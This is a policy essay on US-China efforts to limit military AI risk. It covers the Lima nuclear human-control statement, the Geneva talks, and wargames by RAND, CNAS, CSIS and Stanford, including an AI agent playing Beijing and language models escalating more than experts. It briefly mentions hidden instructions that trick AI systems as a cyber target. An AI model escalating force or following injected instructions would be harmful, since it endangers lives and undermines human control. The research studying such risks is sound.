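The United States did not need Track 2 dialogues to persuade it to support human control of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that in August 2022 the United States joined Britain and France in promising human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that in June 2023, months before the Woodside summit, Sullivan announced that Washington would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the decision.

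Any difference the dialogues made was therefore in Beijing. Sullivan says Chinese officials generally distrust American proposals for reducing risk. They also had a specific reason to hesitate, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse a text from a conference in Seoul that included human control of nuclear weapons, but Xi accepted the principle about two months later.

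The summit is a simpler explanation than expert persuasion, since experts had been making the same argument for years and are unlikely to have suddenly won it in those two months. This was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and the Chinese spokesperson said it focused partly on managing differences during the change of American government. A sentence about nuclear weapons gave both leaders something to announce without requiring either to change a weapon or a procedure. They also had an official channel for agreeing on it. The White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024) lists four meetings between Sullivan and Wang Yi among the contacts that prepared the Woodside summit.

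The dialogues could still have helped modestly. A Chinese official who suspected a trap in the American proposal might have asked the Tsinghua experts, who had discussed the subject with Americans since 2019 and could have said there wasn't one. Nobody has reported such a conversation.

Proof that the dialogues influenced the statement would have to come from inside the Chinese government. A Chinese negotiator could say that a briefing from the Tsinghua team had answered an objection, or a dated memo could show officials adopting the team's language. The published wording does not settle the question, because "maintain human control" appears in the 2022 paper by the three Western powers, while "decision to use nuclear weapons" is closer to the Brookings text. Without better evidence, the most reasonable guess is that the dialogues made the statement somewhat easier for Beijing to accept,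 but that Beijing would probably have agreed to it anyway.

### Why Geneva disappointed

Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and told Brookings it was "diplomatically unprepared". The differing expectations he describes may stem from how each side described the Woodside meeting. The Americans announced talks about the risks of advanced systems, whereas Wang Yi announced talks on AI without saying what they would cover.

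The delegations also differed. The foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania, rather than an agency that regulates AI, led China's delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation, specialised in technology and security. In Project Syndicate, Karman Lucero links that choice to an American preference for focusing on concrete risks that the government can manage directly.

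Six months earlier, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) had warned Washington in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* to find out which Chinese agency it would be dealing with. They expected the internet regulator and the science ministry to compete for the role, but the diplomats took it and both agencies attended in support.

Chinese critics put more of the blame on American policy. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, argue that Washington could not expect a productive dialogue while it was restricting China's technology industry. In their view, the quarrel over sanctions drew attention away from the risks that both countries faced. But they agree with Hass that the two governments expected different results.

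Some observers judge the meeting more kindly. Harjani points out that the officials who attended were mid-level and were not aiming for substantive results. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* even says the Geneva meeting produced the agreement in Lima. Sullivan's account fits the dates better, since more than a year of negotiation must have begun before Geneva. He says the session had no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

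Geneva was also a poor place to pass on what the unofficial dialogues had learned. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) observes that most Track 2 participants came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. Brookings had urged the governments to discuss military AI and how to avoid unintended escalation, but they sent diplomats, technology officials and regulators, and nobody from a defence ministry. Neither readout mentions military AI.

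Sun and Zhang suggest that governments authorise a Track 2 meeting before each official round, so that experts can compare the two sides' aims. This would be an easy improvement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich three months before the Geneva talks and discussed six glossary terms, including "autonomy" and "lethality". If officials had asked them what each government wanted from Geneva, the teams might have discovered the mismatch in time.

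### Cheap talk about launches, a costlier signal about Russia

The Lima statement is close to cheap talk as a promise about nuclear weapons. CNAS (2022) had already noted that both countries' nuclear command systems still required human decisions, so the presidents were promising to continue what they already did. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

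A public promise by two presidents constrains them a little, because being caught breaking it would embarrass them. Suppose a government secretly plans to automate its launches, and that it would gain 5 from being believed and lose 50 from being exposed. If the chance of exposure is 2%, its expected loss is 1, so it will make the promise as readily as an honest government would. The promise helps distinguish the two only when the chance of exposure rises above 10%.

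That chance is probably small, because an outsider cannot see how a government would make a launch decision. Sullivan says inspectors can count missiles and warheads but can hardly determine how many algorithms a country has or what they can do. Neither government has offered to let the other check.

If Sullivan is right about Russia, Xi accepted minor diplomatic friction by agreeing to language that Moscow opposed. He would have had less reason to do so if China had no interest in working with Washington on nuclear risk. Americans could therefore learn something from the statement about Beijing's willingness to negotiate, though almost nothing about its missiles.

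### What the statement leaves undefined

The presidents defined neither "human control" nor "the decision". If an AI early-warning system falsely reported forty incoming missiles and recommended immediate retaliation, a president with six minutes to respond could order a launch without breaking the promise, because a human would have made the decision. Writers in *War on the Rocks* make the same general point, that preventing AI from taking over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

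The three Western powers' 2022 promise is better on this point because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. China has accepted a narrower commitment than the United States had already made.

Governments could also disagree about whether automatic retaliation counts as a human decision. During a crisis, a leader might switch on a system that would fire if an attack destroyed the capital. One government could argue that the leader made the decision by switching it on, and the other that the machine made it by firing. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams defined meaningful human control differently, which suggests that such a disagreement is quite possible.

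The presidents also promised nothing about using AI against each other's nuclear forces. Either country could use AI to track the other's missile submarines or break into its command network while keeping its own weapons under human control. The statement established a limited shared norm, but it did not add to the two sides' shared vocabulary or help them agree on whether such acts would cross an escalation threshold.

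### Reaffirming and widening it

Sullivan said in Lima that he had received no assurances from Donald Trump's incoming team about the statement. The new administration was lukewarm about safety talks at first, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments spent more effort on export controls for chips. They held no formal discussion of AI risks between the Geneva talks and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue. In Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, which extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons, at least in general terms.

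Chinese scholars have proposed more specific extensions. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested strengthening the commitment with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks across nuclear command, control and communications. Since Sun considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic, the two countries would have to agree which uses to forbid. According to Tsinghua CISS, scholars and retired officers could continue this work unofficially until governments are ready for it.

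AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants red lines for AI in nuclear command, and wants the two countries to address critical infrastructure and autonomous systems that escape control. Cai adds that China will not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States has written alone. Washington might have trouble meeting this condition if it simply offered Beijing the 2022 text.

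Sun would also bring in Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the United Nations. Britain and France have already promised more than the Lima sentence does, so for them it would be a step backwards. Russia's agreement would matter most, but it has opposed such language before. Beijing is probably better placed than Washington to ask Moscow, but asking would expose the same difference between China and Russia that made the original statement so slow to negotiate.

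## Games with allied teams: RAND's 2020 wargame and later exercises

The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but a crisis between China and the United States would probably start with ships, aircraft and drones, and might involve American allies from the first day. RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the Pentagon and other government bodies, ran a wargame of such a crisis and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Huh Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether a conflict in which machines make the decisions would escalate at machine speed.

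### A blockade by one destroyer

Wong's team set its game in a future where China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. According to a move-by-move account that Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published in December 2020, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, though its less modern forces still carried crews. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and uncrewed craft took more of the risks.

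China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", the central AI system that advised China's commanders. The attack achieved little, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. The Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no action.

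China next blockaded Japan, but on its AI's instructions it sent only one destroyer to close one port. This bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.

When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths in the game, and Wong recalls that the game was different afterwards.

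China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the ships' defences, and the allies suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of missile range. China declared victory and the game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next. Sasakawa's account records no move by South Korea.

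### Why people died in a war of machines

Before the game, the designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. For a while the players treated machines as expendable. Sasakawa thinks China may have considered its submarine campaign low-risk because it was hitting uncrewed cargo ships and aircraft. The allies tolerated some losses, then responded with an attack that killed people. On that reading, the escalation was clearly inadvertent.

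The blockade failed as a signal for a different reason. The Americans could not tell whether China had sent one destroyer to one port as a warning, as a test of their reaction or as the first step in something larger. If the idea came from an AI system, the Chinese players may not have been able to explain its purpose either.

One of RAND's findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is plausible in general, because a machine can fire before anyone has considered whether it should. But the moves Sasakawa describes illustrate it poorly, because the blockade was puzzling rather than fast, and the allies had time to decide that China had gone too far before they sank the submarine. Sasakawa blames the machines' obscure reasoning and the low psychological barrier to attacking unmanned craft, and slower machines would not have removed either problem.

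RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines face the enemy's fire. People can stop to think, and losing a drone creates little pressure for revenge. The reverse arrangement, which was roughly China's in the game, is the most dangerous, because machines make unexpected choices and people die as a result.

However, the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would escalate. This one game is weak grounds for an allied government to give its own machines more freedom, because China's team also had more aggressive aims, which could explain why it kept the initiative.

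A real Chinese government might also have ignored such odd advice. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that participants in a tabletop exercise and other research discounted the output of AI decision aids. By contrast, a commander near the USS Vincennes in 1988 mistakenly deferred to the Aegis combat system. People may be more sceptical of a machine when discussing nuclear weapons than when they have only minutes to decide in combat.

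### Autonomy settings as signals of resolve

Players in RAND's wargame set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, explains the logic with a naval blockade. The defender switches its weapons to a permanently autonomous mode and tells the approaching fleet that the weapons will fire on anything that crosses a line. This is an extreme way for the defender to tie its own hands, because it removes the chance that a human commander will lose their nerve at the last moment.

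An example with invented numbers shows why it might work. Suppose Red would gain 10 by sailing through Blue's blockade unharmed and lose 40 if Blue's weapons fired. If p is the probability that they fire, Red's average gain from crossing is

10(1 − p) − 40p

This is positive as long as p is below 0.2. Red thinks a human commander would fire only one time in ten, so it crosses. An autonomous system would fire nine times in ten, and Red would lose 35 on average by crossing. A chance above one in eight that Blue has switched to the autonomous system is enough to deter Red.

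Sacks distinguishes four situations, depending on whether the weapons do what they should and whether the defender has got the message across.

| | The rival has received and believed the warning | The rival has not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons work predictably** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons do not** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen there. But the approaching fleet can hardly tell it from a tripwire bluff. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists things a rival could not readily verify about uncrewed systems, including whether a system is running autonomously or by remote control, and what it will do if somebody attacks it or comes too close. Blue could announce that its weapons were autonomous while an officer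 still decided whether to fire. It could also actually make them autonomous but keep an override, in which case it would not really be committed to firing.

A sincere switch also risks attacks on ships that obey. If the weapons wrongly fire on 1% of ships that stay outside the line, and 50 such ships pass in a week, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 40%. Such an attack would punish Red for obeying and break the other half of Schelling's bargain, the promise not to shoot if the rival stops.

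The game offers little evidence that the signal worked. China saw the autonomous missile defences at the Senkakus and still blockaded Japan. The autonomous setting may have deterred an attack on the ships, but a defence that mainly shoots at incoming missiles does not threaten a country planning a blockade elsewhere.

RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, "especially deescalation". If an enemy ship slows down, turns away and switches off its targeting radar, a captain may conclude that it is backing down, while software that looks for threats and openings might classify it only as an easier target. Sacks's similar explanation is that designers often program such systems to decide quickly and exploit opportunities.

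But RAND presents this as an implication for deterrence, not as something its players observed. Sacks goes further, writing that "recent wargames have demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than humans do. If Sacks is referring to RAND's game, that claim is too strong.

### Reassuring Tokyo while deterring Beijing

An American deployment to Japan is supposed to convince China that attacking Japan would mean war with the United States, and to convince Japan that the Americans would actually come. Strategists call the first purpose extended deterrence. Sacks recalls Glenn Snyder's image of troops abroad as a "plate-glass window" that an aggressor has to break before it can reach the ally. Although the American brigade that went to West Berlin in 1961 could not have beaten the Soviet army, the Soviets would have had to kill Americans to take the city.

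A squadron of drones is a weaker tripwire than a crewed force, because an American president could accept the loss of fifty drones more easily than the loss of fifty sailors. RAND's game only partly supported this worry. It suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a reduced commitment.

The two findings can both be true if rivals and allies pay attention to different things. A rival considers what Washington would do after losing the drones, while an ally may care more about whether the Americans are still spending money, sharing plans and joining exercises. Drones also need people on land to launch and repair them, and those people would be within range of Chinese missiles. RAND says only that uncrewed systems "could affect" America's ability to assure its allies.

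Autonomy settings make it harder to satisfy both audiences. Japan might welcome an autonomous setting as proof that the United States would not hesitate, or it might fear that a software error near its coast would start a war. Japan would suffer the consequences of that error even if it had no say in the setting.

Allies may also disagree about when a machine may fire. Suppose an American and a Japanese warship are sailing together. The American ship automatically shoots down any drone that comes within five kilometres, while the Japanese ship needs an officer's approval. On Monday a Chinese drone flies close to the Japanese ship and nothing happens. On Tuesday it flies just as close to the American ship and is shot down. Beijing might think the alliance had changed its policy, even though neither navy had.

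Shared sensors would make this worse. If the Japanese ship's radar spotted the drone and the American ship's computer fired, Japan would have helped start a fight that its own rules were meant to prevent. Allies can at least compare their rules in private before a crisis. In RAND's game, the Americans and Japanese used the same missile defence setting during their joint exercise, so the game did not test what happens when allies' rules differ.

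### What a single game can show

RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation observes that a wargame's result depends on the participants, and a different Chinese team might have stopped after the failed blockade. The technology was also imaginary. Neither country had deployed large numbers of such systems near its rival's forces in 2020, so somebody presumably had to guess what an AI adviser would recommend. The single destroyer may therefore be better evidence of how people in 2020 expected AI to behave than of how AI behaves.

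Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that games about combat and games about politics need different information, and that designing one game to handle both rigorously is very hard. Heath warns against using combat games to answer questions about deterrence, escalation control or alliance politics. RAND used its game to study all of these at once, so its account of how the fighting spread is more useful than its findings on whom the allies reassured.

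The distinction also applies to more recent drone games. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues, 2026), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a game about long-range submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones seemed promising for surveillance before a war, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. These findings help a navy decide what to buy, but they do not show whether Beijing would see a swarm of drones near its coast as a defensive precaution or the start of an attack.

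Researchers can get firmer evidence by repeating a simpler game. Rautenbach explains in *Play to prevent* that experimental wargames focus on a few variables, such as whether players have AI advice, so that researchers can trace cause and effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis simulations from early 2023 in which the organisers randomly varied how much experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. A later US-China game varied the accuracy of AI weapons and the training of their crews. Researchers could adapt RAND's game in a similar way, giving half the groups a crewed submarine and half an uncrewed one, and then compare how often China launched its missiles.

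Wong makes a more modest case for a single game, quoting Thomas Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list things that have not occurred to them. The RAND game did well by that standard, because its designers had not expected a war between machines to turn deadly in the way it did.

### The CNAS workshop on a crowded South China Sea

In 2023 CNAS held a workshop in Washington on rules that might stop uncrewed systems from starting a war. A staff member of Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, attended and described it in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The account is friendly to the project, as one would expect from a funder. A fund run by Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000, and Founders Pledge had steered another $100,000 towards the workshop.

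The participants included serving and former American policymakers, active and retired senior officers, diplomatic experts and people from leading AI companies. Some had recently met Chinese experts in a Track 2 dialogue and told the others which ideas they thought Beijing might accept. Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese participants. Although serving officials attended, the meeting was not a Track 1.5 dialogue with China.

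The subject was urgent because the Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, largely to compete with China. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander, had drafted a paper showing that existing rules fitted such machines badly. For example, a 2014 agreement between the American and Chinese militaries appears to exclude uncrewed warships from its definition of a military vessel. Under the agreement, commanders should not shine lasers at people on the other side's ships, but it does not mention blinding a drone's sensors. Other rules require lookouts, which an uncrewed ship cannot provide.

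Jacquelyn Schneider, who also designed scenarios for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, ran the exercise. In its scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea. Schneider divided the participants into groups and asked them to imagine how the crisis would develop, depending on which confidence-building measures China and the United States had adopted beforehand.

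This design suits the question better than a single run would, because groups facing the same crisis can compare the effects of different measures. It is less useful for studying alliances. The Philippines gave the Americans a reason to be there, but Founders Pledge does not describe anyone playing the Philippine government, which might have had its own views on deploying large numbers of armed drones in the area.

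### Rules that China might not follow

The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them. In *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (Breaking Defense, March 2024), Shugart argued that Washington would concede little, because it would probably program its drones to follow such rules anyway. The rules would at least keep American drones from adding to the confusion. CNAS proposed a declaration coordinated with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, then small changes to existing agreements with China, and later more ambitious ones.

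Such a declaration would reveal little about the signatories' intentions, particularly as CNAS's proposal would let them suspend the rules at any time. It could still prevent accidents. A Chinese captain who knows that American drones always turn to starboard can avoid hitting one without trusting Washington's intentions. But Shugart concedes that Beijing might become more suspicious if the Americans wrote the rules first.

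CNAS recommends concentrating on things the other side can observe, such as a drone's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. It also wants a way to announce that an uncrewed craft is out of control. Such a warning could be more believable than the claim of malfunction in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play if it came before anyone was hurt, because an attacker would not want its target to keep away from the drone or prepare to shoot it down.

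The evidence that rules of this kind work is mixed. CNAS says the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement reduced collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies but did not end them. India and China's agreements to limit weapons along their border did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, although the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. In March 2023 a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that the pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew, but CNAS doubts that better rules would have stopped a pilot who meant to interfere.

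Shugart also reports that scenario exercises suggest the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, because each side might find it useful to attack the other's drones. Destroying a drone is more serious than a protest but less serious than killing people, so it gives a government a way to respond short of war. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder and thinks it could be stabilising.

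RAND's game is evidence against Shugart's idea that drones can act as a pressure valve, because the destruction of uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Attacking drones can limit escalation only if both governments consider it less serious than attacking crews, and if the injured side can retaliate against another machine. In the game, the allies lost a drone that had been hunting a crewed submarine, and that submarine was the obvious target for retaliation. A navy that wanted to rely on the pressure valve would need to keep its crews well away from the drones.

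None of these exercises produced a norm that rivals share. The United States has had more success with a separate Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, announced in The Hague in 2023. Breaking Defense reports that more than 150 representatives of over 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss implementing it. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But in March 2026 Horowitz was still describing an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, the idea behind the CNAS project, as something governments could adopt.

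### Lawmakers against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's developers trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The exercise had no rival or allied delegation and was not a dialogue. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) describes the subject of the exercise as AI-enabled cyber threats and what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

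The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese military exercise so large that it effectively quarantines Taiwan. American intelligence also suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that the army would need to send forces abroad. A Defense One reporter who saw the opening writes in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that the players were unsure whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse.

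Each side distributed tokens across ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as stolen credentials, false sensor readings and hidden instructions that trick an AI system. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The lawmakers first spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened the main transport hubs, the agent added attacks on the logistics software and IT companies that the military relies on. In the last round, it attacked undefended AI tools that schedule cargo, corrupting the information people use to make decisions.

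CSIS was impressed by how the agent adapted, but the rules made some success almost certain. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who sees this can put six tokens on each of five targets and win them all. Rearranging the defences does not help, because an attacker who moves second with the same number of tokens can always find at least one weak target. Real defenders face a similar disadvantage, so the lesson may well be right, but the game could have shown it without an AI agent.

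The game showed that a trained agent could find gaps in a defence. CSIS also writes that it demonstrated how effective such an agent can be at "mimicking Beijing", but nobody compared the agent's choices with those of Chinese officials, who might have worried that crippling American ports would turn a limited crisis into a war. An agent that learns from past hacking operations has plenty of examples of attacks but few of Chinese leaders deciding not to attack.

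A three-day port closure is an ambiguous signal because it could be a warning, a preparation for war or the start of one. CSIS recognises that American leaders would be trying to work out which while they were also trying to mobilise. If the exercise had included Chinese participants, the lawmakers could have asked them afterwards what the closure meant. Red Kraken could have given an answer, but it would not have been evidence of what Beijing intended.

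The politicians' published reaction was mostly about competition. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican who took part, calling for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". That is a natural response to losing ports to a machine in the game, but a rival that fears such a lead may feel more pressure to act early. CSIS recommended more money for games with AI agents and better protection for commercial logistics software.

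Neither CSIS nor Defense One mentions a team for Taiwan, Japan or any other partner. American forces heading to Taiwan would probably use bases in Japan, and the Japanese government would have to decide whether to allow this while its own ports might be under attack. A Japanese team could have asked whether the United States had been silent for three days because it was repairing its railways or because it had decided not to intervene.

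## A US-China crisis game played by experts and by language models

Nobody compared Red Kraken's choices with those of people playing the same role. Researchers, most of them at Stanford, had already tried that kind of comparison with another game about Taiwan. In their study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played the game in 48 teams, and language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, played it hundreds of times. The people and the models never faced each other. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author, also designed scenarios for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the CNAS workshop.

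### A misfire near the Taiwan Strait

The game is set in 2026, and the players act as deputies to American cabinet members and have to advise the president. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American carrier group has sailed towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter. Nobody is hurt and the American commander does not shoot back, but the crews struggle to keep track of so many boats and aircraft.

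The commander wants to switch on a new AI defence system that nobody has used in a crisis. It connects the ships' weapons, tells friend from foe and ranks targets. It can fire by itself or wait for a human, and firing by itself makes it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

In the first move, each team recommends rules of engagement by choosing one or more of seven options. The options range from holding fire at all costs to shooting at any Chinese vessel that comes close. Teams can also let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a human fires, or leave both to humans.

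The organisers randomly gave each team one of four descriptions of the system, which differed in the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In tests, the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time. The crew had either basic computer-based training, with only some having used the system itself, or thorough training in conditions much like the crisis.

In the second move, the president has authorised the system regardless of what the team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. People on Chinese social media call the dead fishermen heroes and demand punishment. The organisers tell the team that the system did not perform as intended and ask for a response, which can include diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations or an attack.

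A second random draw decides how China behaves. In the milder version, China condemns the Americans and announces military exercises but calls for calm, and its boats leave the area around the carrier group. In the harsher version, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China moves to control the sea and air around the island.

### What changed the experts' advice

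China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the last two results as "no effect", which is more than 48 teams can establish. About 24 teams received each description of the system's accuracy. If half the teams in each group chose some option, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be

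1.96 × √(0.25/24 + 0.25/24) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points. The experts could have trusted the accurate system noticeably more often without the game detecting it.

They may also have had good reason to treat the two systems alike. Over 300 encounters, a system that judged 80% of threats correctly would make 60 mistakes, and one that judged 97% correctly would still make nine. If a single mistake could start a war, a careful adviser might want a human to approve every shot from either system.

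The paper gives more precise figures for how consistently teams behaved. Teams that chose an aggressive option in the first move had a 94% chance of choosing one again in the second (95% confidence interval 86–100%). For teams that first chose a de-escalatory option, the corresponding figure was 65% (50–78%). The researchers' definition of "aggressive" includes gathering foreign intelligence and having humans both choose the targets and fire. They call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

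### Whether China would believe it was a misfire

The game cannot show whether a rival would mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack, because the players know that the system malfunctioned, they represent the country that fired, and China's actions are scripted. Participants in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play at least had to consider whether the victim would believe the explanation.

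The American teams adjusted their response to China's, which suggests what might happen next. If Beijing wrongly concluded that the deaths were intentional and retaliated, an American government might treat the retaliation as the start of a planned invasion. But the game makes an invasion plan unusually easy to infer, because the players are told about Xi's secret speech. A real government might see only angry statements and ships leaving port.

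The results also bear on INHR's hope that good testing records would make a claim of malfunction more credible. The American players were briefed on the test results and the crew's training, but neither detectably changed their advice. Chinese officials would have less reason to trust this information, though after an accident they would have more reason to study it.

Researchers could test this by reversing the roles. They could tell teams playing the Chinese government that an American destroyer had killed fishermen and that Washington blamed the ship's software. Half the teams would also receive the software's test records. Researchers could then compare how many teams in each half believed Washington's explanation, to measure how much the records added to its credibility.

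### A rival whose AI the players did not understand

The games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* had 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led the fictional Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The Pentagon agency that had paid for the US-China nuclear dialogue helped fund the study.

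The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. Purple behaved identically in both, and the briefings differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group learned how much AI Purple used in its armed forces and government, and that the two countries were roughly balanced. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

Purple's moves followed a script that made the crisis worse whatever Green did. The first round was a stand-off over territory. In the second, Purple fired missiles at bases in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked much more widely and hit Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

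In the first round, knowing more about Purple's AI made no significant difference to the kinds of response the players chose or to how forceful they were overall. On a six-point escalation scale, however, the group that understood Purple's AI chose the mildest level ten times, compared with four for the other group. The group that did not understand it chose level three for 60% of its responses, compared with 36% for the group that did. CSIS interprets these level-three choices as probing to find out what Purple could do. The groups did not differ significantly in their second-round targets or in their estimates of nuclear risk in both later rounds.

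One result was significant. In the third round, the players who did not understand Purple's AI chose harsher conventional strikes, and some argued that Green had to "escalate to de-escalate". The better-informed players kept their strikes limited so that Purple would still have a way out. This is plausible, but CSIS made at least six comparisons. If the extra knowledge had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is

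1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Somebody should repeat the experiment before a government relies on it.

CSIS also concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". Its games cannot show this, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS suggests that future games include a rival without AI.

The players' discussions are more useful for understanding signalling. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance equipment to the region but worried about how Purple would interpret it. Players in the better-informed group feared that Purple's automated warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They took some comfort from the idea that software trained on past crises would rate war as unlikely. By the third round they were discussing how to signal to Purple's leaders and its algorithms at the same time. Software might therefore have to classify a signal correctly before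 any official sees it. The game could not test whether such a signal would work, because it had no Purple player or algorithm to receive one.

### What models gain and lose as players

Forty-eight teams of experts is a lot for a wargame, but language models can play many more games. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues ran each version of their language-model experiment 80 times, with ten simulated teams of six each playing all eight combinations of accuracy, training and Chinese behaviour. League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players let researchers run hundreds of games in hours instead of dozens over months. Researchers can also change one sentence of the briefing and rerun the game with everything else the same, whereas human players remember the previous game.

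The Stanford group asked a single model to write a whole team's conversation and then fill in the team's answers. Like the experts, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o responded significantly to China's behaviour but not to accuracy or training. The models matched the experts less closely on individual actions, and the more capable ones did worse. Of the 21 actions available across the two moves, the oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

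GPT-3.5 ordered ships to fire at nearby Chinese vessels in 23 percentage points more games than GPT-4 did, with a margin of error of nine points. It was also about 17 percentage points more likely to fire when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

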